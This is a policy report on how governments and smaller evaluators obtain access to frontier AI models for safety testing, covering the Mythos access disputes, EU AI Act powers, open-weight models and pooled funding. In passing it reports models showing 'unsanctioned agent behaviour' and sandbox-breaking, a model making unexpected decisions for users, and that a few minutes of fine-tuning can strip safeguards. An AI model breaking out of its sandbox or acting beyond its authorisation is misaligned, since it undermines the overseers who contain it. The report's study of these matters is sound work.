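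A senior US official, whom Politico did not name, said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. If so, the policy did not stop the institute from testing GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, though the Americans may have finished testing it first. The press accounts describe a request and mention no legal order.

It is also unclear how many models the institute lost access to. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the reports to mean that the institute would not get Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI had launched on 22 September. But ministers never confirmed that it had lost access to any model other than Mythos 5.1.

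In October the US administration let developers resume sharing unreleased models with the institute, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In November the institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

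Britain regained access through high-level lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Few small countries could arrange anything similar, and a university or non-profit couldn't.

### Were there good reasons to hold the models back?

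There is a serious security argument for keeping a model like Mythos from the public at first. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, according to Anthropic, the preview found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. If only a few trusted organisations have the model for the first weeks, they can repair some of those flaws before criminals find them.

The White House made a similar argument for testing first. It wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners.

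In an open letter criticizing the June order, 42 security leaders argued that other models had comparable abilities, that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, and that the controls mostly hurt defenders. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the research paper that led to the order, said the researchers had asked the models to fix faulty code and then manually, in several steps, turned the fixes into scripts for testing the repairs. In her view, developers can't remove this ability without making their models worse at repairing software (iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*).

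Anthropic also objected that if a narrow way around the safeguards were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release anything. It had a commercial interest in saying so, and Moussouris had assessed the paper at its request. But Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly criticises Washington for using economic coercion to control frontier AI while saying little about regulation.

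The security argument justifies delaying a public release much better than it justifies excluding government testers. More than 50 organisations had Mythos Preview in April. Adding an institute that already handles secret material would have increased the risk of a leak only slightly, and another team might have found dangers that the first testers missed.

However, if Anthropic gave an unreleased model to fifty national institutes, a leak would be a real possibility, and some institutes might pass discoveries made with it to their own intelligence services. A security-conscious developer therefore has good reason to give only a few governments access, and those of small countries are unlikely to be among them.

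A rule that lets Americans test first would do little harm if the developer then waited for everyone else to test the model before releasing it. But if the developer releases the model as soon as the Americans finish, foreign testers will get even less time than the few days that some evaluators have now.

### Why voluntary agreements are fragile

The British institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. A developer can legally refuse to share its next model, and the institute has nobody to appeal to.

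Around the time of the Mythos 5.1 dispute, the institute published findings about what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was retaliating. But a developer that wanted to punish an evaluator for an embarrassing report could do so by withholding a model, without giving a reason.

The developer's government can also end access to the model, and may not need a law to do so. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need the government to approve which partners get their most restricted models. The White House says participation is voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.

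The US government also relies on voluntary agreements to test models. By May 2026 it had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But a developer that refused the US government would have to worry about another letter like the one in June, and Britain can't threaten anything comparable.

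Secrecy about which models are tested makes the problem worse. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release. Narayan answered that the government does not give a running commentary on which models are being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This may help keep developers cooperative, but it also means the public may not find out when one of them stops cooperating. If the institute published a list of the models it had tested before release, a refusal would be obvious and might do the developer more harm.

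Narayan seems to understand how weak his position is. When asked in October whether the restored access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has asked AI companies to work with the institute on new standards. He has also offered its expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A small state would do well to accept, but it would be relying on model access that Britain itself can't guarantee.

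### What the EU can demand

The EU is the main exception to all this, because it has a legal right to test some models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mostly through its AI Office. The Act gives it four main powers:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and any further information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying.
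- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. It can require access through an API (a connection for software) or other technical means, including the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

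For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that the Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Leading models are well above that threshold.

Article 92 also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. This could give a university group or a small testing company access to a closed model that it could not have gained by asking the developer. Outside experts could also help the AI Office, which has had trouble hiring.

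These powers would have been less useful in the disputes of 2026 than they look, because they mainly apply to models on the EU market, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 off general sale. However, according to The Decoder, EU guidelines treat a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. The Commission could try to use this interpretation against a developer that keeps its best model to itself, but the developer would probably contest it.

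The procedure also takes time, because the AI Office has to consult a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and its request for access must give reasons and set a deadline. The delay matters little if the model will be on sale for a year, but it is a problem if the aim is to warn people before the release.

If the United States again forbade a developer to serve foreigners, EU law could not make the developer break American law. The developer would probably withdraw the model from Europe, as Anthropic did in June, leaving the AI Office little to test. But if the United States only made an informal request, like the one in September, the developer could tell the White House that it had no choice, because European law required it to provide access and the United States had not forbidden it.

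Other governments have fewer legal ways to get access to a model. The US export rules used in June let officials withhold a model from foreigners but don't oblige a developer to let anyone test it. The Illinois audit law makes large developers hire an outside auditor, but that doesn't help a government in Nairobi or London that wants to run its own tests.

### Studying open-weight models instead

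No developer or government can take back a model once people around the world have downloaded its weights. Gomes argues that such open-weight models are one of the most realistic ways for poorer countries to gain their own AI capacity. Evaluators could also test these models when developers of closed models refuse them access.

One of the largest is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026, promising to publish the full weights by 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Stored at one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up 2.8 terabytes, almost nine times the memory of the four A100s that a typical academic group can use.

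The table gives rough hardware requirements, assuming Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, rented in eight-chip machines at $3 per chip per hour, as in the earlier examples.

| Task | Memory for the model | GPUs | Rent for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a compressed version (half a byte per parameter) | 1.4 terabytes | 16 | $12,000 |
| Run it at one byte per parameter | 2.8 terabytes | 24 | $17,000 |
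| Retrain every parameter | about 45 terabytes | at least 320 | at least $230,000 |

Retraining requires so much more memory because the standard method stores several extra numbers for each parameter, about 16 bytes in total. Evaluators can often avoid this by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Gomes cites a finding by the British institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes of training can be enough to remove a model's safeguards.

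So $17,000 would pay for a serious study of one of the largest open models, and many institutions that could never test Mythos can afford that. They would also need an engineer who can run a model across several machines, and renting chips could cost more when they are scarce. An evaluator that only wants to send the model questions can pay a hosting company by the token instead of renting hardware. If that company cuts off access, the evaluator can look for another.

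Evaluators who have the weights can also do things that developers of closed models rarely allow. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when it encounters ambiguity. An outside team could, for example, look for the cause inside the model, retrain the model and publish the results without asking Moonshot.

But K3 is not a good substitute for the best closed models. On 23 July the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities, which Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. K3 was better than any earlier open-weight model at turning software flaws into working attacks, but it was much worse than the leading closed models and never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on that test. It occasionally completed an attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest closed models succeeded in most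 attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

The gap may be somewhat different in practice. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so ordinary customers would get less out of these models. K3's overall score also came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which leaves a wide margin of error.

If a government wants to know what criminals can do with a model that no company monitors, K3 is a better choice than Mythos, and the answer is worrying. But testing K3 won't reveal whether the newest closed model has acquired a dangerous ability that no earlier model had. A government that can test for that ability only once an open model has it will learn of the danger months late.

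Evaluators still need somewhere to run the model. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found that only 30 countries had public cloud centres offering GPUs, and that China and the United States had almost half of these centres. A government that can't recall the weights might still be able to stop a cloud company from renting out the chips.

Future models may not be open either. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict later versions, for instance if somebody used one to attack Chinese interests. Evaluators would keep the models they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind the frontier with each release. Meta and Nvidia, however, are both working on open models, and the review of new models that US officials were planning in August would cover only closed ones, according to TechCentral.ie's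 *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

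## How does dependence affect a smaller actor's say in AI governance?

Institutions that can't test a model alone can join a test run by a better-equipped institute. Their staff are usually credited as co-authors of the report, but the lead institute makes most decisions about what to measure and how to score it. This gives smaller actors less say over testing methods and the technical standards based on them. It has much less effect on their say over laws and international agreements, where a country's market size and diplomatic position usually matter more than its ability to run a benchmark.

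### Four questions about an evaluation

Adan and colleagues have studied this kind of dependence in the most detail. They examined twelve African evaluation projects and the Network's three joint tests, and asked about four things in each case:

- Power: who decides what to test and how (design authority), and who controls the resources (infrastructure authority)?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use those resources, and for how long?
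- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it fit the place whose risks it is meant to measure?
- Independence: can the evaluator choose what to test, publish the results and keep going without anyone's approval?

An evaluator can have one kind of authority without the other, and its authority over a test's design can also be weak. An institute may write tasks or translate data for a test while others decide what counts as harm or as a pass.

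Those decisions can change the result. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026), the report on the Network's 2025 agent exercise, describes models that began to carry out a malicious request and then paused to ask for clarification. Human reviewers counted this as a failure, but some AI judges counted it as a pass.

Combining the two kinds of authority gives four possible arrangements, which Adan and colleagues call configurations:

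| | Evaluator controls at least some of the infrastructure | Others control the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator leads the design | Constrained independence (Sunbird, SAfriSenti) | Dependent innovation (AfroBench, Uhura) |
| Others lead the design | Execution without design (the EU AI Office in the agent exercise) | Extractive collaboration (the African hospitals in the ultrasound study) |

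Each arrangement needs a different remedy. A longer grant would let Sunbird continue testing, but it would help the hospitals only if they also had people to design a study and a partner willing to let them do so.

Some of the labels are harsh, though. Adan and colleagues also class Kenya's part in the agent exercise as extractive collaboration, even though Kenyan staff wrote tasks, analysed results and co-authored the report. They use the same term for an American study of medical AI that took its information on African herbal remedies from published papers and guidelines. The study can fairly be criticised for having no African-affiliated author, but reading published papers is quite different from collecting patients' scans.

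### Who controlled the African projects?

Adan and colleagues started with more than 200 sources, looked closely at 47 and kept twelve projects. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their disagreements. They rated the independence of the African participants as none, minimal, partial or high.

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti got a high rating, because each controlled its design and its resources. The Hewlett Foundation gave Sunbird a grant but had no say in the design. SAfriSenti had no specific funding, but its volunteers helped label a collection of more than 115,000 tweets in five languages.

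AfroBench was more ambitious, combining 22 datasets and 15 kinds of task. Its African designers could publish what they liked, but because they relied on credits from Google and OpenAI, they could not be sure of testing the next generation of models.

Uhura was even more closely tied to a developer. To create it, Masakhane, a community of African researchers, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages, then used the translations to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI provided free credits and employed several of the co-authors. Adan and colleagues rated both AfroBench and Uhura as partly independent.

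Adan and colleagues' main conclusion is that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because they define partial independence as control over design and publication combined with reliance on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw. A project with only design authority could not have scored higher, whatever happened in practice. They admit that their definitions partly create the link between infrastructure and independence, but they still present this limit as a finding from the cases.

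Such reliance was common among the cases. African teams led the design of six of the ten projects that ran models, and four of those six depended at least partly on resources that a provider could withdraw. None of the commercial programmes that supplied these resources offered long-term access that renewed automatically.

Adan and colleagues don't report that any provider abused this position. But their sample may make the problem look smaller than it is, because a team that never obtained any computing power would probably have had nothing to publish.

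### Who ran the models in the joint tests?

If poverty alone caused dependence, richer countries would not be dependent. To check this, Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in the Network's three joint tests. This gave them 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the last test.

In the first test, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 on three benchmarks. The second, in February 2025, covered safety in ten languages as well as cybersecurity. The third, in July 2025, tested whether AI agents would commit fraud, leak sensitive information or carry out cyberattacks.

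| Member | Tests it led or co-led | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France, South Korea, EU AI Office | 0 | 1 each |
| Canada, Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Every institute that led a test also ran models in it. But seven of the 29 records are blank, because the report on the first test names only its three leads. A zero in the table means that nobody documented a run, so one may still have taken place.

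Kenya's role grew over time. In the second test, its staff reviewed the models' answers in Kiswahili and analysed the results. In the third, they also wrote ten tasks on fraud, about an eighth of all the fraud tasks. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya and France as the only two members outside the leads that contributed new tasks. But according to Seah and colleagues, the French tasks came from an existing benchmark, AgentDojo, so Kenya seems to have been the only member that wrote a new set of tasks for the exercise.

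Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform, wrote the guides for human reviewers and led the analysis. Kenya had put African fraud risks into an international test without gaining control over how to measure them.

### Was Kenya's role a choice?

The main reason to doubt that Kenya's role was simply a result of its limited means is that Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that documents can't show whether either country chose its role. Seah and colleagues say that members split up the cybersecurity analysis "for efficient division of resources", which is a sensible reason for ten institutes not to repeat the same work.

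The cost of computing is also a poor explanation. The multilingual test used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and its data are in a public repository, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). Gemma 2 fits on one high-end GPU, which would cost about $72 a day at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, and Mistral Large needs only a few. In the agent exercise, each model attempted 156 tasks on fraud and leaks in Kiswahili. Running both models once would have cost about $600 at the price of just under $2 per attempt reported by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

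Kenya's institute could presumably have found that much money. It may have lacked staff time or been happy to use a platform that Singapore had already built. As a remedy, Adan and colleagues propose that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. This would be cheap for tests like these but much harder to arrange for an unreleased closed model.

A participant that runs no models can also be more willing to dissent than the framework suggests. Canada used its section of the multilingual report to criticise the test's design. Its reviewers judged Cantonese answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some prompts about illegal behaviour described acts that are legal in Canada. One concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. The joint report included this criticism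 even though Singapore led the exercise.

### Did the scoring fail the members with least control?

The AI judges in the agent exercise did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers disagreed with them on about 40% of the Kiswahili results. Korea's reviewers disagreed with them on 12% of the fraud results and 27% of the leak results in Korean. The judges were usually too lenient, so a country that relied on them would have thought the models safer than they were.

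Adan and colleagues point out that the scoring worked worst in the languages of people who had the least control over it. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, isn't a member of the Network. They add that the records can't show that this lack of control caused the failures.

The earlier multilingual test supports that caution. Vij and colleagues report that the AI judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan had co-led the exercise. Disagreement exceeded 5% in six languages, but not in Kiswahili.

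A more ordinary explanation is that one of the two models used as judges in the agent exercise officially supported only English. The leads had a reason to include it, since the exercise was partly meant to test how well different models work as judges. Kenya's reviewers then measured how badly the judges did in Kiswahili, which provided a useful warning even though Kenya had little control over the exercise.

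Kenya's lack of control probably hurt it more when the results came out. One of the two models handled only 16% of the fraud tasks in Kiswahili safely, but it is identified in the report only as "Model B", so a bank in Nairobi that reads the report won't know which model to avoid. Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly about improving testing methods, which makes the anonymity easier to understand. But an institute that had run the same tasks itself could have decided whether to name the model, and naming a model gives its developer a reason to fix the problem.

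### How testing capacity shapes standards

An institute that builds good testing tools can influence evaluators who have never worked with it. Singapore ran its part of the agent exercise on its own software, Moonshot. The cybersecurity part used Britain's Inspect software and a statistical method the British institute had developed. It also used an American version of a hacking benchmark, even though the United States did not take part. An institute that joins the Network next year could write its own software, but using these tools would save it months and mean accepting the choices built into them.

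The same thing can happen with legal rules. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Of the 136 provisions they found on evaluating or verifying AI, only two mention human uplift testing, which measures how much more a person can do with a model than without it. One is in the EU's code of practice for developers, and the other is in the British institute's approach to evaluations. Governments without experience of such tests apparently haven't thought to ask for them, or don't know how.

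Technical expertise can give even a small organisation some influence. METR has a contract to help the EU AI Office with its methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI. It may therefore have more say over how Europe applies this part of its law than many European governments do. Adan and colleagues complain that standards such as AEF-1 have mostly come from organisations that already have the resources to meet them.

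But testing capacity doesn't give a government power over developers. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, and Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain has the best-funded institute and 12 binding provisions that touch on general-purpose AI, but none of those provisions imposes a duty on model developers.

Most of the other rules are weak too. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, only six are in binding law, and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Schwab and colleagues count two that require developers to test their models, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although their summary says that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires this. Either way, nearly all of these governments have made it easier to study frontier models without requiring developers to act on the results.

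### Can laws and markets replace testing?

Some governments with little testing capacity have passed more binding rules than those with a lot. Brazil is not a member of the Network, but Schwab and colleagues found 18 binding provisions there, more than anywhere except the EU, which had 26. Britain had 12, and Japan, which has helped lead a joint test, had none.

Brazil's binding rules mostly concern the use of AI in settings such as courts and election campaigns, so enforcing them doesn't require access to an unreleased model. A court can require an audit of the AI system it uses, and an electoral authority can punish someone who distributes a deepfake.

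Governments can also get results without passing a law. Japan requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to complete checks before release and again after a major update. An expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues said that companies understand guidance from a Japanese ministry to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Another expert said that companies resisted at first, but that chatbots on commercial websites there now tell customers they are AI.

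These examples support Leicht's view that middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI because they have little hope of controlling how American companies build it. Schwab and colleagues found that most of the rules in their sample already focus on use. But such rules leave out some of the worst risks. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rule on how banks and courts use it won't prevent that.

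The EU is the only jurisdiction in the sample with a realistic chance of changing the models themselves, and people disagree about how far its influence extends. Some argue that developers can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full safety documents, since writing extra documents is cheap compared with training a model. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and that making a different version for each market would be expensive.

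Both arguments seem right about different rules. A Kenyan regulator shouldn't expect to receive a risk assessment just because a developer wrote one for the EU. But if EU rules lead the developer to train a model to refuse requests about weapons, the developer has little reason to sell a more dangerous version in Kenya. The effect would be weaker for safeguards that the developer can turn on or off by country, such as filters on what users type.

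Kenya would find it harder than the EU to make its own demands. It has a bill that would put strict duties on AI providers and let a regulator accredit auditors, but its parliament has not passed it. The EU's economy is roughly 150 times as large as Kenya's, so a developer that would accept an expensive rule to stay in Europe might leave Kenya to avoid it. Kenya could reduce this risk by asking for documents that developers already have to give the EU. It could occasionally add a requirement of its own where the extra cost would be small, such as a fraud test in Kiswahili.

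### Getting into the negotiations

Better testing wouldn't necessarily get a small country into the most important talks. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Developers in these two countries build most of the leading models. Britain isn't part of the dialogue, though it tests models more thoroughly than almost any other government. If the United States and China discuss an incident that affects people in Britain or Kenya, those countries will have to rely on one of the two governments to pass on what it learned.

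Smaller countries can be left out of larger negotiations too. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, the only binding international treaty on the subject. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American, the other six were rich, and none was African. Ghana and Cameroon joined the committee responsible for the convention as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

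Hosting a summit gives a country more influence over the agenda. South Africa, which held the G20 presidency in 2025, has no frontier developer and doesn't belong to the Network, and Schwab and colleagues found no rules there that specifically addressed general-purpose AI. Yet the leaders' declaration from Johannesburg called for AI to be "development-oriented" and for help with building capacity in poorer countries, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The United States stayed away from the summit and declined to join the declaration.

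*The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, which found that each host added its own interests to the group's work on AI. Italy, for example, brought in labour rights, and Indonesia brought in tourism and disaster response. The best-known result, a set of principles adopted under Japan in 2019, is not binding. So a host can get its concerns into the text fairly easily, but it can't make other countries act on them. Most small countries will never have the chance to host, because they aren't members of the G20.

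Smaller countries can still organise among themselves. In autumn 2026, Norway and Finland, with fewer than six million people each, led a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that Britain was absent and describes the statement as "just a call to action", though a promising one.

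### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to reach an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented the country as an honest broker in a divided world. During the 2008 financial crisis, small G20 working groups agreed on principles for each country to apply, and Burnham wants to copy that approach, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

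IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists the proposal's four parts. Humans would keep control of AI systems, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. Burnham hopes leaders will agree to it in Manchester in November 2027.

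Britain seems to be gaining influence without a frontier developer, but it is relying partly on its testing capacity. Burnham cited the AI Security Institute when he announced his plans for the G20, and the institute is expected to propose international technical standards before the group's leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. If other governments start from the British draft, Britain will have shaped the details before the negotiations properly begin. South Africa had the same opportunity as host, but it had no comparable institute to write a technical draft.

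Britain will still need approval from the United States and China, and cooperation from the companies. The Greek news site enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, summarising a Politico report, says that the US administration resists international regulation and that few people know what form the agreement will take. A source told Politico that success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Making the text so vague that it changes very little may be the easiest way to get everyone to sign.

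Smaller countries have the most to gain from the part on independent assessment, but whether it helps them will depend on the details. If the agreement says only that experts should assess companies, American and British institutes could simply keep testing models in English and sharing the results with each other. Kenya isn't in the G20, but the African Union is, and the Union could ask that assessments cover widely spoken African languages and that the published results name the models.

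## Would pooled money and shared public computing close the gap?

Pooling money would make testing affordable for countries that can't pay for it alone, and a shared team need not cost much. But the big public computing programmes mostly serve researchers and companies in one country or region, and safety is only one of many things they support. Shared computing also gives developers no reason to hand over an unreleased model.

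### Ten countries and one testing team

Economists call something a public good if its producer can't stop people from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Published test results fit this description well. When Singapore publishes a finding about a model, Ghana can act on it for free and Singapore loses nothing. But Nagar and Eaves (2025) point out in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that the producers of public goods capture little of the financial return, so they usually need outside support.

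Suppose ten countries could share the five-person evaluator described earlier, which would cost about $2.2 million a year. Suppose also that its published results would be worth $500,000 a year to each country. Together they would gain $5 million a year, more than twice the cost. But no country would pay for the team alone, because it would spend $2.2 million to gain $500,000. If all ten split the cost equally, each would pay $220,000 and come out $280,000 ahead.

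Each country would do better still if the other nine paid. It would get the full $500,000 without paying anything, and each of the others' shares would rise only to about $244,000. The remaining members would have the same incentive to drop out until only five were left.

| Paying countries | Cost to each | Net gain to each | If one more leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $220,000 | $280,000 | The other nine still gain by paying, so the leaver gets the results for free |
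| 6 | $367,000 | $133,000 | The other five still gain by paying, so the leaver gets the results for free |
| 5 | $440,000 | $60,000 | The other four would each have to pay $550,000, so the team closes |

Without some way to hold members to their promises, the fund would therefore tend to shrink to five countries, and one bad budget year in any of them could end it. The result would be the same even if each of the ten countries could easily afford the whole bill.

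The same incentive affects how much testing countries do. Esposito and Zhang model a benchmark producer that captures only a fraction, α, of the value its work creates for society. The producer stops investing once another dollar of work would return less than a dollar to it, even if society would gain more than a dollar. If ten identical countries share the benefit of testing equally, α is 0.1, and a country acting alone stops when another dollar of testing would still be worth $10 to the group. Esposito and Zhang describe private producers, and they assume that α is below one rather than measuring it, but the same reasoning applies to governments that consider only their own citizens.

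Because countries differ in size, a large one may gain enough from testing to pay for it alone, as Britain does. A regional pool may work better than a global one for tests that mainly matter to small or poor countries. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, for example, would get most of the benefit from a fraud test in Kiswahili. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, mention regional institutes as a way to represent countries without each having to create its own.

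### What a membership fee changes

A fund could show its results only to members. A country that refused to pay would lose the whole $500,000, so all ten would have good reason to join. But an eleventh country that couldn't afford the fee would lose the results too, even though sharing them would cost almost nothing, and outsiders could no longer check the work.

It would probably be better to publish everything eventually, but let members choose the tests, see the results a few weeks early and get help applying them. In the example, every country would want to pay as long as these privileges were worth more to it than the $220,000 fee. The head start would have to be short when people are in danger, since a scam that threatens bank customers in Kenya may threaten those in Tanzania too.

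Governments can also make their pledges conditional, so that nobody pays unless all ten sign. A country that refused would stop the project and lose its own $280,000 gain. Conditional pledges help start a fund, but they don't stop a government from leaving two years later, so members would also need to commit money for several years at a time.

The Network is an obvious place to try pooling money. In late 2024, it had no secretariat or budget of its own, and the British and American governments did most of the organising. Adan, Guest and Araujo, who wrote their proposals at that time, suggest voluntary contributions at first and perhaps later a formula based on factors such as economic output. The money could pay for a secretariat and let poorer members join projects they couldn't otherwise afford.

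If the Network's members split the $2.2 million in proportion to economic output, the United States would pay nearly half, the EU almost a third, and Kenya less than $5,000, which almost any government could afford. This estimate uses rounded figures and counts France as part of the EU.

### Public computing in the United States

Several governments already provide shared computing to people who could not buy it themselves. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) has led a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) since January 2024. According to NSF, 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations contribute computing, data, software or training to the pilot.

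Nagar and Eaves estimated in 2025 that NAIRR provided computing equivalent to about 5,000 H100s, and judged this too little for US researchers. By September 2026, NAIRR had supported over 800 projects, or roughly 300 a year. If each project had an equal share for a year, it would get about 16 H100s, four times as many GPUs as a typical academic group can use. In practice, some projects need far fewer and others many more.

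Applicants must work at an American university, non-profit or public agency, or at an American start-up with a federal grant, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Awards last twelve months. One of the five subject areas in the call for proposals covers safety, reliability, security and privacy. Others include cancer treatment and manufacturing.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects, two of them relevant to safety. A team in Louisiana studied whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The National Deep Inference Fabric, at Northeastern University, will let researchers examine how large models process information internally. Sharing helps here because a group with four GPUs could use the shared cluster to study a model too large to load on its own machines.

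Five showcase projects are a poor guide to how much of NAIRR's computing goes to safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives an older estimate for NSF's grants. It examined a random sample from 2018–2022 and found that about 10–15% of annual AI funding supported "trustworthy AI", which includes fairness and privacy as well as robustness and interpretability. If the same share of NAIRR's computing went to this work, it would get the equivalent of 500 to 750 H100s. Nvidia's gift to British researchers should pay for more than twice as many.

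NAIRR relies on donations. Nvidia committed $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and the effects of AI on society. That is less than the annual computing bill estimated earlier for a single thorough evaluator. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

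NSF is now trying to turn the pilot into a lasting programme. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The money will pay for a national portal, user support and coordination, so it won't add many chips. In August 2026, NSF announced a separate $100 million programme to help up to ten regional groups of states, universities, companies and philanthropies pool money for their own computing. But NAIRR still has no permanent legal status, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*, although a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally.

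Even a permanent NAIRR would not match the companies. In FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, NSF's acting head of computer science, accepts that the agency will be "priced out of" the very highest end. She argues that researchers can still test new ideas just below that level, as long as they don't fall too far behind. That seems right for most research on open-weight models, but much less so for experiments on how training shapes the largest models.

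### Public computing in Europe and elsewhere

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers and shares them among European users. Nagar and Eaves put its budget at about €7 billion for 2021–2027. In April 2026 it reported that it had procured 12 supercomputers and was overseeing 19 "AI Factories", centres that support small companies and start-ups, along with 13 smaller branches (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

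Small companies and start-ups can use the machines for free, and EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists three options. Playground access lets beginners try the technology. Fast Lane access provides up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, and Large Scale access provides more than that for up to a year.

At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, 50,000 GPU hours would cost $150,000. The ten-day study of Kimi K3 would use about 5,800, so one Fast Lane award could cover eight such studies, or fewer if EuroHPC's chips have less memory. That is generous for a small European testing company. However, *Access calls for AI factories*, from LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, says the free access is for "innovation purposes", so the company would have to persuade reviewers that testing somebody else's model counts. It would also compete with start-ups that want to build products.

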